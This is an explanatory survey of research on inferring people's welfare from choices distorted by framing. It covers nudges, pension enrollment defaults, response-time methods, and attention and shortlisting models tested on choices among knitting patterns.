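The left-hand side applies the distortion from frame f₂ to the ordering that the person displays in frame f₁, as if that ordering were their welfare ordering. The property holds if the result is the same as applying the distortion from f₂ alone to their actual welfare ordering.

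Under satisficing with a fixed standard, a second display overwrites the effect of the first, because the display determines the order of the satisfactory options and does not affect the others. Under limited search, the first display can still affect the ranking. Suppose the shopper's true ranking is c ≻ a ≻ b ≻ d. A first page showing a and b moves them to the top, giving a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d. Treating that as her true ranking and showing a and d on the first page instead gives a ≻ d ≻ b ≻ c. Applying the same page to her actual true ranking gives a ≻ d ≻ c ≻ b, so the order of b and c still depends on the earlier display.

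Proposition 2 says that under frame cancellation, the observer can never rule out any frame as worse than another, however much data they collect. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any two frames f₁ and f₂ that lead to different behavior for some remaining candidate ≻. Let ≻₁ be the ordering that a person with ≻ displays in f₁.
2. By frame cancellation, a person whose true ranking was ≻₁ would behave exactly like a person with ≻ in every frame. So ≻₁ is also a candidate.
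3. If ≻₁ is the truth, f₁ causes no mistakes. But f₂ does, because in f₂ the person displays something other than ≻₁. So f₂ cannot be better than f₁ for every candidate.

The observer can never rule out that a given frame is the right one, meaning that whatever the person does in it is best for her.

Benkert and Netzer describe a family of mechanisms with this property. The person can sort the options into tiers, from best to worst, but cannot tell which option within a tier is better, so the frame decides. The sizes of the tiers determine the behavior, where m is the number of options:

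| Sizes of the tiers, from the top | Resulting behavior |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, …, 1 | She always displays her true ranking |
| k, 1, …, 1 | She satisfices with perfect recall, and k options are good enough |
| k, m − k | She satisfices with no recall, and k options are good enough |
| m | The frame decides everything |

The last row includes someone who always takes the default when there are two options. The person in the first row also satisfies frame cancellation, but only because frames don't affect her choices, so there is no bad frame to rule out.

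To choose a frame in the other cases, the observer needs information that choices don't provide. For example, a display that puts c first is more likely to help the shopper if people similar to her usually prefer c to a. Benkert and Netzer mention this possibility and add that an observer who also knew how much better one option was than another could compare how harmful the mistakes are.

### How many observations it takes

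When every welfare ordering is identifiable, the observer will find an optimal frame by watching the person in every frame. There may be many frames, so Benkert and Netzer ask how few observations are enough in the worst case if the observer chooses each frame based on what the earlier ones revealed.

Under limited search with at least three products, identifying the ranking takes two or three observations. In the four-product example, the first page held a and b, and the observer learned that a was better than b and c better than d. The second page held a and d, the better product from the first pair and the worse one from the other. If d had turned out to be better than a, the ranking would have been c ≻ d ≻ a ≻ b. If a had turned out to be better than d, and b better than c, the ranking would have been a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ d. In both of these cases, two observations are enough.

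The observer needs a third observation only if exactly half the products fit on the first page and that half is an odd number. For example, suppose there are six products, shown three at a time. After one observation, the observer can label the products on the first page a₁, a₂ and a₃, from best to worst, and the others b₁, b₂ and b₃ in the same way. The pairs a₁ and b₃, a₂ and b₂, and a₃ and b₁ matter because any of them might be in third and fourth place in the true ranking. The observer would then need to know the pair's order to decide which product belongs on the first page, and the shopper reveals that order only when both products are on the same page. Because each page holds three products, the second observation always splits at least one of these pairs, which may be the one in third and fourth place.

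For other mechanisms, learning can take much longer. The m options can be ordered in m! ways, where m! is m multiplied by every smaller positive whole number. As long as at least two orderings remain possible, some frame that the observer hasn't yet used will rule out at least one of them. A well-chosen sequence of frames therefore leaves only one ordering after at most m! − 1 observations.

Benkert and Netzer show that some mechanisms require all of these observations. In the one they construct, each frame tests a single ranking, and the person's behavior either confirms that ranking or rules out only that one. In the worst case, the observer must rule out every ranking except the true one, which takes 23 observations for four options and 3,628,799 for ten. The example shows that a guarantee of eventual success may be useless in practice. It does not show that learning about real people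 takes anywhere near as long, because they designed the mechanism to reach the limit.

These counts come from the April 2015 working paper. The abstract of Benkert and Netzer's August 2016 revision still includes results on the quantity of information, and adds an application to saving. The abstract of their 2018 article in the *Journal of Political Economy* omits both and describes only the conditions under which choices can or cannot reveal the information that nudging requires. According to the University of Zurich account, the published work still includes the contrast between satisficing and considering a limited number of options.

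### Frames the observer sees only in part

An observer may know how a shop arranged its shelves but not whether the shopper was tired, distracted or in a hurry. Benkert and Netzer model this by grouping frames. The observer sees which group applied but not which frame within it. A welfare ordering stays in the consistent set if at least one frame in the group could have led to the observed behavior.

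One of their examples has two options and three frames. To give it a concrete setting, suppose the observer can tell whether a person is buying in a shop or online, but not whether she is in a hurry in the shop. She behaves as follows:

| True preference | In the shop, not in a hurry | In the shop, in a hurry | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | takes a | takes b | takes a |
| b | takes b | takes b | takes a |

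If she ever takes *a* in the shop, she prefers *a*, and buying online is best for her because she always takes *a* there. If she has taken only *b* in the shop and *a* online, she may prefer *b*, in which case the shop is best, or she may prefer *a* and have been in a hurry on every shop visit. If she does prefer *b*, more visits will never prove it, because the observer can't tell whether they have seen every choice she might make there.

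Identifiability is therefore no longer enough. For each rival ordering ≻′, there must be a frame in which the person's behavior differs from anything someone with ≻′ might do in any frame of the same group. In the table, a person who prefers a meets this condition because nobody who prefers b ever takes a in the shop, but a person who prefers b doesn't meet it. Even when the condition holds, the observer may have to wait a long time, because they can ask the shopper to come back to the shop but can't ensure that she arrives with time to spare.

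### Ranking frames in other ways

An observer who assumes nothing about how frames distort choices cannot use Bernheim and Rangel's criterion to choose between frames. If a person takes x from a set of options in one frame and y from the same set in another, the criterion does not rank x and y, so it does not rank the frames either. Frames matter only when they change what people choose, so the criterion cannot help whenever the choice of frame matters. As Benkert and Netzer note, Bernheim and Rangel had already concluded that nudging requires some evidence about mistakes that does not come from choices.

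If one option is better in every respect, the better frame is the one in which more people choose it. In an experiment by Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017), describing health plans in plain language cut the share of people who chose a clearly inferior plan from 48% to 18%.

Most decisions involve tradeoffs that the observer can't resolve for the person. Caplin and Martin (2020), in *Framing, Information, and Welfare*, show that the observer may still be able to rank two frames without assuming anything about what people prefer. They do assume that frames affect only how well people understand their options, and that people choose sensibly given what they understand. The observer also has to know both the frame and the facts of each decision.

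In a hypothetical example, employees choose between a cheap health plan and an expensive one. Sometimes the only difference is that the cheap plan costs less, whatever happens to the employee's health. At other times the expensive plan gives better access to doctors. The employer can describe the plans in the usual wording or in plain language.

| Share choosing the cheap plan | Usual wording | Plain language |
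|---|---|---|
| Same access to doctors | 80% | 90% |
| Expensive plan has better access | 20% | 70% |

Employees respond much more strongly to the difference in doctors under the usual wording, even though the first row makes plain language look better. Someone who knew nothing about the doctors could reproduce the plain-language results from the usual ones by randomly switching about 3% of those who chose the cheap plan to the expensive one, and about 63% of those who chose the expensive plan to the cheap one. Random switching cannot make choices better informed, so the usual wording is better under any preferences that fit the data.

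In this setting, Caplin and Martin find that their method identifies a better frame in two-thirds of all the data sets that fit their assumptions. The method assumes nothing about tastes, but it still assumes something about how frames affect choices. If plain language made the cheap plan more attractive for reasons unrelated to understanding, for example by making it seem more familiar, the conclusion would no longer follow.

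Response times, which helped to interpret a voter's lopsided errors, can also help to rank frames. *Time is Knowledge* (2024) considers two frames that push people towards different options. It uses the speed of each choice to estimate how many people truly prefer each option, and therefore which frame leads the majority to the option they prefer.

Call the options 0 and 1. People choose faster when an option seems much better to them, so in the frame that favors 0, those who truly prefer 0 should choose it sooner than someone who is indifferent. In the frame that favors 1, those who truly prefer 1 should likewise choose it sooner than someone who is indifferent. If the two frames are equally strong, an indifferent person takes the same time in both. Everyone else prefers one option or the other, so the observer can look for a time limit at which the two groups add up to the whole population:

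share choosing 0 within the limit in the first frame + share choosing 1 within the limit in the second frame = 100%.

If the shares are 40% and 60% at a limit of two seconds, then 40% of people truly prefer option 0 and 60% prefer option 1. The second frame is better for the majority, even if nearly everyone chooses the option their frame favors. But if one frame influences choices more strongly than the other, an indifferent person will take different amounts of time to choose under each, and the estimate will be wrong.

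## Pension defaults: recovering preferences across a population

In April 1998, a large American health care and insurance company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a retirement savings plan run through the employer. Before then, employees joined only if they signed up. Under the new system, they contributed 3% of their salary unless they opted out. The company's own contribution stayed the same, at 50 cents for every dollar an employee saved, on savings of up to 6% of salary, yet enrollment rose from 49.1% to 85.9%.

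Suppose an employee always follows the default, staying out of the plan under opt-in and staying in under opt-out, whether she truly prefers to be in or out. Both welfare orderings then remain in the consistent set however many times she changes jobs. Because always following the default satisfies frame cancellation, we can never infer from her choices which default is better for her.

The company's records contain even less than that, because each employee appears only once, under the default in force when they joined. In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (2018), Goldin and Reck show how much an observer can still learn by comparing groups of employees. The figures below come from this working paper rather than the article published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020.

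### Four assumptions

Goldin and Reck want to assume more than Bernheim and Rangel do, but less than a full account of the distortion. For the pension plan, their assumptions are:

1. The default does not affect whether an employee is better off in the plan or out of it.
2. The employees who faced one default would have behaved like the others if they had faced the other default.
3. Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers that choice.
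4. The default pulls in only one direction, so nobody would sign up under opt-in but leave under opt-out.

The first assumption can hold even if filling in a form takes effort, as long as that effort doesn't change which outcome the employee prefers. It fails if employees take the default as advice. Goldin and Reck doubt that this happened, because employees whom the company had not enrolled automatically did not move their contributions towards the 3% default rate. The second assumption is plausible because employees who joined before and after the change were similar in pay, age, sex and race.

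The third assumption is the easiest to doubt. An employee might stay out of the pension under both defaults only because she gives too much weight to having money now. The method would count her as preferring to stay out, and comparing defaults can't reveal a bias that works the same way under both. Impatience that only makes her put off the decision doesn't violate the assumption, as long as she chooses well when she makes it.

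Nobody can test the fourth assumption directly without seeing the same people under both defaults. Evidence against it would be that automatic enrollment lowered participation in some group of employees, but participation rose in every group Goldin and Reck could distinguish.

Under the third and fourth assumptions together, a default is much like a highlighted product. An employee's choice reveals what she prefers only if she goes against the default.

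### From two enrollment rates to preferences

Write p_in for the share of employees who enroll under opt-in and p_out for the share who enroll under opt-out. Under opt-in, the only people who sign up are those who would be in the plan under either default, so they make up a share p_in of all employees. Under opt-out, the only people who leave are those who would be out under either default, and their share is 1 − p_out. These two shares come from different employees, but the second assumption lets the observer add them:

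share who choose consistently = p_in + (1 − p_out)

share of consistent employees who prefer the plan = p_in / (p_in + 1 − p_out)

Take an illustrative example, with invented numbers, in which 90% of employees enroll under opt-out and 40% under opt-in.

| Type of employee | Under opt-in | Under opt-out | Share of all employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always enrolls | in | in | 40% |
| Never enrolls | out | out | 10% |
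| Follows the default | out | in | 50% |

Half of the employees are consistent, and 80% of them prefer the plan. The other half follow the default, so their choices don't reveal their preferences. The share of all employees who prefer the plan could therefore be anywhere from 40%, if none of the followers prefer it, to 90%, if all of them do. It is 80% only if followers prefer the plan at the same rate as consistent employees.

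The fourth assumption fails if some employees are contrarians, who always go against the default. If 5% are contrarians, the observer counts them both among the 40% who sign up under opt-in and among the 10% who leave under opt-out. The true consistent groups are then 35% and 5%, so 87.5% of consistent employees prefer the plan. Overlooking contrarians pulls the estimate towards one half, so the 80% estimate becomes a minimum. As many as 10% of employees could be contrarians, in which case only 30% are sure to prefer the plan, and the range for the population widens to between 30% and 100%.

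If some employees are contrarians, most employees may enroll under both defaults even though most would prefer not to. Suppose 60% enroll under opt-in and 70% under opt-out. These rates fit a workforce in which 30% always enroll, 30% are contrarians who do the opposite of the default, and 40% follow the default. If the contrarians and followers all prefer not to enroll, 70% of employees prefer to stay out of the plan.

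### What the company's employees preferred

In the real data, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those preferred the plan. The first four assumptions alone put the share of all employees who preferred it between 49.1% and 85.9%. To narrow that range, an observer needs to know how followers differ from everyone else. Goldin and Reck express the problem as

share of all who prefer the plan = share of consistent employees who prefer it − cov / share who are consistent,

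where cov is the covariance between preferring the plan and being consistent. It is positive if people who prefer the plan are also more likely to be consistent. Theories of why people follow defaults matter to the estimate only through this one number.

The data suggest that consistency and preference for the plan are positively correlated. Goldin and Reck applied the formulas separately to groups of employees with the same pay band, age band, sex and race, and found that groups with more consistent employees tended to prefer the plan more. After adjusting for the other characteristics, employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000. Among consistent employees, the best-paid were also about 41 points more likely than the lowest-paid to prefer the plan. Only an opposite pattern within the groups could cancel this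 out, which Goldin and Reck consider unlikely.

One remedy is to assume that followers resemble consistent employees within each group but not across the whole company. In the illustrative example, suppose that the workforce consists of two equal groups:

| Group | Enroll under opt-in | Enroll under opt-out | Consistent | Consistent employees who prefer the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-paid | 72% | 92% | 80% | 90% |
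| Lower-paid | 8% | 88% | 20% | 40% |
| Everyone | 40% | 90% | 50% | 80% |

Applying 90% to all the higher-paid employees and 40% to all the lower-paid ones gives a population share of 65%, well below 80%. Most of the consistent employees are higher-paid and most of the followers are lower-paid, so the 80% mainly describes higher-paid employees.

This remedy fails if followers and consistent employees differ in ways the records don't show, as they would if people leave the default only when enough is at stake. Suppose that leaving takes the same effort for everyone, and that employees' gains from enrollment, counting losses as negative, follow a bell curve. In the example, 40% must gain enough from enrollment to justify that effort, and 10% must lose enough to justify it. These two percentages determine the bell curve except for its scale, and under it about 70% of employees gain from enrollment.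 Only 59% of the followers do, because people with little at stake are more evenly split between gaining and losing than people with a lot at stake.

Goldin and Reck estimated both versions with the company's data. All rows of the table rely on the first three assumptions, and all but the first row also rely on the fourth.

| Assumption about followers | Followers who prefer the plan | All employees who prefer the plan |
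|---|---|---|
| None, and contrarians may exist | unknown | 35.0% to 100% |
| None | unknown | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| Consistent employees like the plan at least as much | 0% to 77.7% | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| Same preferences as consistent employees | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| Same preferences within each group | about 71% | about 75% |
| Only the stakes decide who follows, within each group | about 56% | about 69% |

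The last three estimates imply that a clear majority of employees wanted to be in the plan, and they differ by less than nine percentage points. But each is this precise only because it makes an assumption about employees whose choices don't reveal their preferences. Without such an assumption, the data fall just short of showing that half of the employees wanted to be in the plan.

Some outside evidence suggests that the recovered preferences are sensible. Employees had to stay for two years to keep the company's matching contributions, so those expecting to leave sooner had less reason to join. Preference for the plan was lowest among the young and the low-paid, and it was stronger in groups where more people stayed for two years. However, this comparison cannot rule out that impatience is also more common in the groups that leave early.

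### Making the default easier to leave

An employer could turn some of the people who follow the default into consistent choosers and observe what they choose, rather than assuming what they want. Goldin and Reck propose changing something that affects how readily people follow the default but not what they prefer, such as time pressure or the complexity of a form. They illustrate this with hypothetical customers deciding whether a company may use their data.

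| | Usual settings | Simpler settings |
|---|---|---|
| Allow it when they must opt in | 40% | 45% |
| Allow it when they must opt out | 65% | 50% |
| Consistent | 75% | 95% |

The simpler settings make another 20% of customers consistent. The share who always allow the use of their data rises by 5 points and the share who always refuse rises by 15, so only a quarter of the newly consistent customers want to allow it, compared with 53% of those who were already consistent. The remaining 5% of customers still follow the default, so the share of all customers who want to allow it must lie between 45% and 50%. An observer who extrapolated from the customers who were consistent under the usual settings would have estimated 53%, which is too high.

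An employer could give randomly chosen employees a simpler pension form or financial counseling. The method requires that this change makes nobody less consistent. The change also needs to affect a fair number of people. Otherwise, Goldin and Reck (2018) warn in their *Online Appendix*, the estimate can be very imprecise and even biased.

### Low-paid workers in Germany

A German reform offers a rare chance to compare these inferences with the behavior of people observed under both defaults. In 2013 the government began automatically enrolling people in the public pension system when they started "mini-jobs", which then paid up to €450 a month. *Opt-in or Opt-out?* (Bucher-Koenen, Wallossek and Winter, 2026) finds that this raised enrollment in the first month of a job by 23 percentage points, from about 6%. The choice was simpler than in a 401(k) because workers decided only whether to enroll,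 at a fixed contribution of around 4% of pay, and could opt out with a one-page form. Employers paid the same contribution either way, so workers had little reason to read the default as an employer's advice.

Goldin and Reck's formulas, applied to enrollment rates of 6% and 29%, imply that 77% of these workers were consistent and that only about 8% of the consistent ones wanted to enroll. At most 29% of all the workers wanted to enroll. The method therefore implies that most German mini-jobbers preferred to stay out, whereas it implies broad support for the American plan.

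Bucher-Koenen and colleagues also followed workers who started jobs under both systems. Of these, 17% always stuck to the default and 63% never enrolled, compared with 23% and 71% from the formulas for new mini-jobs in general. The two groups of workers are not the same, and those who have held several mini-jobs have had more practice with the form. The default had less effect on experienced workers, which may explain why a smaller share of the workers observed under both systems followed it.

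Followers also differed from other workers in ways that matter for extrapolation. About a quarter of the workers who answered a survey were wrong about whether they were enrolled, and the default had almost twice as large an effect on them as on the other respondents. Half of the workers were short of cash, so locking money away in a low-return pension was of doubtful benefit to them, but they were not significantly more likely than the others to opt out.

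Who follows a default can depend on which option it favors. *Different defaults affect different groups differently* (2025) reports a Dutch survey experiment in which the default was either a three-year suspension of pension contributions or a three-year doubling. Each default raised the share choosing its option by 22 percentage points. But the suspension mainly moved people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, while the doubling moved patient people who did not procrastinate, and especially impulsive ones. An employer who learns what followers of one default want therefore can't assume that another default will have the same followers.

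### Response times in place of an assumption about followers

*Time is Knowledge* compares two frames using a method that can replace the assumption that followers resemble everyone else. The method still requires that the two defaults be equally strong, and that strength of preference be related to speed in the same way for people accepting either default. Accepting a default may take fewer clicks than rejecting it, as long as the difference is the same for both defaults.

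The October 2026 version tests the method on an experiment by the economists Serra-Garcia and Szech, who asked about 600 people during the COVID-19 pandemic whether they would get vaccinated. The default was an existing appointment for one group and no appointment for another, while a third group had to choose without a default. If the third group's choices reveal true preferences, they show how well each method predicts preferences from the other two groups' choices.

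| | Share choosing to stay unvaccinated |
|---|---|
| No appointment is the default | 34.2% |
| An appointment is the default | 30.3% |
| No default | 33.5% |
| Prediction from response times | 33.8% |
| Prediction from averaging the two defaults | 32.3% |
| Prediction from Goldin and Reck's formula | 31.5% |

Response times gave the closest prediction, and did so in 57% of 5,000 resamples of the data. The formula did worse because it assumed that followers resembled consistent people, without adjusting for personal characteristics. However, the test was easy because the defaults moved choices by only four points, so no method could miss by much. With roughly 200 people in each group, the sampling error in the no-default share alone is about three points.

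The strength of a default may depend on the kind of option it favors. *The golden halo of defaults in simple choices* (2025) reports that making an option the default raised its perceived value. The increase was enough to make people choose a pleasurable option more often, but defaults had limited effects when they favored a practical one.

Speed can also reflect how easy the options are to compare, as well as how strongly a person prefers one. Almost everyone would quickly choose a trip to Paris plus one dollar over the same trip without the dollar, though the dollar hardly matters. Choosing between Paris and Rome takes longer, even for someone who cares a great deal, because the comparison is harder. An observer can adjust for people who are generally slow by timing them on another question, but this does not correct for one group finding the pension question more confusing. An employee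 who never opens the enrollment form has no response time to measure.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times from one person's repeated choices can even rank two options she has never compared, if her errors are symmetric and her speed depends on strength of preference in the same way for every pair. Suppose she picks savings plan z over x 80% of the time, and z over y 80% of the time. Because her errors are symmetric, z seems to beat x by more than twice its true advantage as often as it seems worse than x, which is 20% of the time. Those are her fastest choices of z, and they make up a quarter of all her choices of z over x. The time that separates this fastest quarter from the rest therefore depends only on how much better z really is, and a longer time means a smaller advantage. If that time is two seconds against x and three against y, z has the smaller advantage over y,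 so y is better for her than x. We could not have inferred this from her choice frequencies alone without a stronger assumption about her errors.

### What a wrong default costs

Which default does the least harm depends on how much people stand to gain or lose, as well as on how many prefer each option. Suppose that, of 100 people who follow the default, 60 prefer the plan and would each gain $100 a year from it, while 40 prefer to stay out and would each lose $300 a year if enrolled. Opt-in costs the first group $6,000 a year, while opt-out costs the second group $12,000, even though opt-out gives most people what they want.

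*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (Manski and Sheshinski, 2023) makes this point about behavioral economics in general. The loss from a policy depends on how often people choose each inferior option, multiplied by how much worse that option is for them. Experiments usually measure only the choices. In a famous experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose very differently between programs against a disease depending on whether the wording mentioned lives saved or deaths. But every program had the same expected result, 200 people living and 400 dying, so anyone who cares only about the expected number of survivors loses nothing by switching between them.

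The theories of why employees follow defaults also differ in how large a loss they imply. If employees stay with the default only when switching isn't worth the effort, the loss from staying is never larger than the burden of switching. If they stay because they never noticed the form, the loss could be any size. The burden of switching may be real, in which case employees who switch bear it, or it may be partly imagined. Manski and Sheshinski note that a later model by Goldin and Reck allows for both.

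If Goldin and Reck can observe how enrollment changes with the cost of the plan under each default, they can estimate how much money enrollment is worth to people. To compare the two defaults this way, they must also assume that employees ranked by how much they would pay for the plan would be in the same order under either default and under their true preferences. The German survey is a reason to be cautious about that assumption, since a worker who doesn't know she is enrolled may not react to the price at all.

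## Choices among knitting patterns read through rival models

An employee who never notices the enrollment form stays out of the pension plan without having decided against it. Shoppers can overlook products in the same way. Two well-known models of inconsistent choice assume that a person notices only some of the options and takes the best of those. Another assumes that the person sees every option but rules some out before comparing the rest. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* applies all three models to the same choices, starting with this example:

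- From x and y, the person takes x.
- From y and z, she takes y.
- From x and z, she takes z.
- From x, y and z, she takes x.

Her choices between pairs form a cycle, so no single ranking fits them. Each of the three models fits all four choices perfectly.

### Three explanations of a circle

The rational shortlist method, or shortlisting, assumes that the person applies two criteria, always in the same order. She drops every option that another available option beats on the first criterion, then uses the second to choose from what is left. Manzini and Mariotti (2005), in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice*, give the example of an arbitrator choosing among three allocations, here labeled x, y and z. Allocation y is better than z for somebody and worse for nobody, so the arbitrator drops z whenever y is available. The second criterion is fairness, on which z beats x and x beats y. When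 all three are available, the arbitrator drops z and then takes x because it is fairer than y. When only x and z are available, the arbitrator keeps both and takes z because it is fairer than x.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, proposed the model of choice with limited attention. The person has one welfare ordering, and Γ(S) is the set of options she notices when the menu is S. She takes the best option in Γ(S). If Γ could be anything, an observer could always say that she noticed only the option she took, and her choices would reveal nothing. The model therefore imposes a condition:

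if x is not in Γ(S), then Γ(S) = Γ(S without x).

Removing an option she hasn't noticed does not change what she notices. For example, someone who doesn't know a particular laptop exists cannot react when it goes out of stock.

The overwhelming choice model, which Lleras and coauthors published in 2017, has the same structure as the limited attention model but a different condition. If the person notices an item in a large menu, she still notices it when other items are removed. This suits a crowded supermarket shelf, where a product is easier to spot with fewer others around it. Removing products she had overlooked can therefore help her notice another one, which limited attention rules out.

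The table gives one version of each model that fits the example.

| Menu | Choice | Shortlisting: left after the first criterion | Limited attention: noticed | Overwhelming choice: noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | x | x, y | x, y | x |
| y, z | y | y | y, z | y, z |
| x, z | z | x, z | z | x, z |
| x, y, z | x | x, y | x, y | x |
| Ranking she then applies | | z ≻ x ≻ y | x ≻ y ≻ z | y ≻ z ≻ x |

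The best option is z in the shortlisting version, x in the limited-attention version and y in the overwhelming-choice version.

### What all the versions of a model agree on

An exhaustive computer search found 12 versions of the shortlisting model that fit the choices, 11 of limited attention and 6 of overwhelming choice. An observer has to look at the welfare orderings in each attention model's versions to find out what that model identifies.

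| Model | Versions that fit | Welfare orderings among them | Shared by all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited attention | 11 | x ≻ y ≻ z, x ≻ z ≻ y, z ≻ x ≻ y | x is better than y |
| Overwhelming choice | 6 | y ≻ z ≻ x, z ≻ y ≻ x, z ≻ x ≻ y | z is better than x |

Under limited attention, removing an option she hadn't noticed would not change her choice. Removing y from the full menu changes her choice from x to z, so she did notice y. She took x anyway, so x is better than y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under this model, an observer who has her choices from every menu can infer only comparisons of this kind and those that follow by chaining them.

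She took x from the full menu, so she must have noticed it there. Under the overwhelming-choice model, she must then also have noticed x when the menu was only x and z. She took z from that smaller menu, so z is better.

Someone choosing on her behalf would therefore avoid y under the limited attention model, but would avoid x under the overwhelming choice model, even though she picks x when all three patterns are available. An observer who finds both models believable and keeps every ordering that either one allows is left with five of the six possible orderings, and no pair is ranked the same way in all five. If her attention satisfied the conditions of both models, only z ≻ x ≻ y would fit her choices.

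Bernheim and Rangel's model-free criterion gives another answer. It ranks x above y and y above z, because she never chooses y when x is available or z when y is available. It leaves x and z unranked.

Masatlioglu and colleagues also describe a case in which limited attention makes this criterion wrong. A supermarket has two aisles with room for two products each, and a customer looks only in the first. Products x and y come in boxes too big to share an aisle, and y goes in the first aisle whenever it is in stock. The customer therefore never takes x when y is available, and the criterion ranks y above x. But suppose that her true ranking is t ≻ x ≻ z ≻ y:

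1. With all four products in stock, the first aisle holds y and z. She takes z.
2. When y sells out, x moves into the first aisle beside z. She takes x.
3. When z sells out as well, t moves in beside x. She takes t.

Removing y changed her choice from z, so z is better than y. Removing z changed her choice from x, so x is better than z. It follows that x is better than y, which is correct. The model's ranking contradicts unanimous choices, as in the earlier example of the four options, but the mechanism is much easier to believe. Bernheim's reply to such cases also applies here, since evidence that she never visits the second aisle would justify setting aside some of her choices.

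Even if the attention condition holds, the inferred ranking may not capture everything that matters to the person. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that inattention can reflect preferences. A knitter might skip the lace patterns because she knows she dislikes lace, and an observer who treated this as an oversight would recommend patterns she has good reason to ignore.

### Which criterion is welfare?

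In all 12 versions of the shortlisting model, y beats z on the first criterion and z beats x on the second. We can't infer welfare from either ranking alone, because the model does not specify which criterion, if either, measures what is good for the person. Bernheim's relabeling objection therefore applies here as well.

Treating the second criterion as the welfare ordering makes shortlisting look like an attention model. In the arbitrator's case, it would also make z the best allocation, even though y is better than z for somebody and worse for nobody. Using the first criterion alone leaves most pairs unranked. Giving the first criterion priority and using the second to rank the remaining pairs reproduces the original circle, with y above z, z above x and x above y.

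The right interpretation depends on the criteria. Manzini and Mariotti mention an investor who eliminates portfolios that are too risky and then picks the one with the highest expected return. Both criteria matter to the investor, so an observer would need to know how much return makes up for a given risk. If a shopper eliminates products because of ugly packaging and then compares their quality, quality may be a good guide to her welfare.

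### Dresses and ponchos

*Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* tests the models on real choices from two online experiments that the economist Paola Manzini ran with members of Ravelry, a social network for people who knit and crochet. In one, 277 people chose among four knitted dresses, making one choice from each of the 11 possible menus of two or more. In the other, 336 people chose among five ponchos. They faced 16 of the 26 possible menus, all except those with three items. Everyone received a knitting pattern as a reward, and some also received yarn.

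In the dress experiment, 195 people each made choices that fit a single ranking, and 82 chose inconsistently. In the poncho experiment, 169 fit a single ranking and 167 did not. The table shows the share of inconsistent people whose choices each model fits perfectly, and the same share for simulated people who choose at random.

| Model | Dresses: people | Dresses: random | Ponchos: people | Ponchos: random |
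|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting | 5% | about 1% | 9–10% | 0.2–0.3% |
| Overwhelming choice | 62% | 35% | 62% | 21% |
| Limited attention | 91% | 37% | 100% | 100% |

The limited-attention model fits everyone in the poncho experiment, but it also fits all 10,000 simulated people who choose at random, so the fit isn't evidence for the model. Because the three-item menus are missing, an observer can assume almost any pattern of attention that would account for the other choices. In the dress experiment, people faced every menu, so their choices can contradict the model, and it fits real people far more often than simulated ones.

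Shortlisting is much easier to refute. It cannot explain someone who prefers one pattern to each of the others in pairs but chooses a different one when all are offered, because a pattern that loses to the favorite in a pair cannot eliminate it from the full menu. Shops may produce this behavior by adding a decoy, a product that is clearly worse than one of the others and makes that one look attractive. Limited attention can explain this if the decoy draws attention to the product it resembles.

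How well a model does depends on how the observer penalizes it for fitting random choices. Subtracting the rate at which a model fits random choices from the rate at which it fits real ones favors limited attention for the dresses and overwhelming choice for the ponchos. Dividing the real rate by the random rate favors shortlisting in both experiments, though the large ratio for the dresses is based on only four people.

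### From thousands of versions to a few

When a model fits a person's choices, many versions of it usually do, which can limit how much the choices reveal. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* therefore filters out versions that are further from rational choice than necessary. For the attention models, the filter drops a version if another has the same welfare ordering and has the person noticing at least as much in every menu and more in at least one. For shortlisting, it drops a version if another contains all the same comparisons and adds some.

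The table gives the average number of versions of each model per person, counting only the people whom that model fits. The shortlisting rows differ in how consistent the criteria must be. A transitive criterion that ranks a above b and b above c must also rank a above c, while one that only has to avoid cycles can leave a and c unranked.

| Model | Dresses: before the filter | Dresses: after | Ponchos: after |
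|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisting, transitive criteria | 24 | 4 | 32 |
| Shortlisting, criteria without cycles | 480 | 12 | 95 |
| Shortlisting, cycles allowed | 768 | 32 | 640 |
| Overwhelming choice | 664 | 11 | 53 |
| Limited attention | 1,932 | 8 | 79 |

For one person in the poncho experiment, nearly 351,000 versions of limited attention fit before filtering.

The reductions are large, but for the attention models they do not narrow down what is good for the person. Four dresses have only 24 possible rankings, so most of the 1,932 versions repeat a ranking with a different account of what the person noticed. The filter compares only versions with the same ranking and always keeps at least one version of each ranking that fits. In the example with x, y and z, it cuts the limited-attention versions from 11 to 3 and the overwhelming-choice versions from 6 to 3, but the same three rankings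 remain in each model.

The filtered count is still useful as an upper limit on the number of rankings. On average, at most 8 of the 24 rankings of the dresses are compatible with limited attention. For two people, only one version survived the filter, so their choices identify a complete welfare ordering under this model. Their choices would also identify that ordering without the filter, but it would be harder to see among all the versions.

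A stronger filter could remove some rankings by favoring versions in which the person notices more, even when the versions' rankings differ. In the example, it would eliminate x ≻ z ≻ y under limited attention, because x ≻ y ≻ z fits the choices with the person noticing at least as much in every menu and more in one. The researchers warn that this could throw away information about welfare. Assuming that people notice as much as their choices allow may be a reasonable way to tidy up a list of explanations, but using that assumption to decide which of two products is better for someone requires evidence that people really are that attentive.

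The shortlisting filter makes a similar assumption about comparisons. If a knitter's second criterion leaves y and z unranked, the filter replaces it with criteria that rank them, in either order. This treats an absence of preference as missing information, although the knitter may in fact have no preference between the two.

### A perfect fit or a usable answer

An observer can also keep the rational model and allow a few mistakes. The usual measure of mistakes is the smallest number of choices that must change for one ranking to explain them all. In the example, changing only the choice between x and z makes everything fit x ≻ y ≻ z, and every other ranking needs at least two changes. The rational model therefore yields a single ranking with one mistake in four choices, whereas the limited-attention model fits all four choices but leaves three rankings possible.

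The same thing happened with the knitters. For people with inconsistent choices, an average of about 1.5 rankings fit best in each experiment, and typically only one did. Most of these fits required one or two changes. The researchers describe a trade-off in which a perfect fit may come with poor identification.

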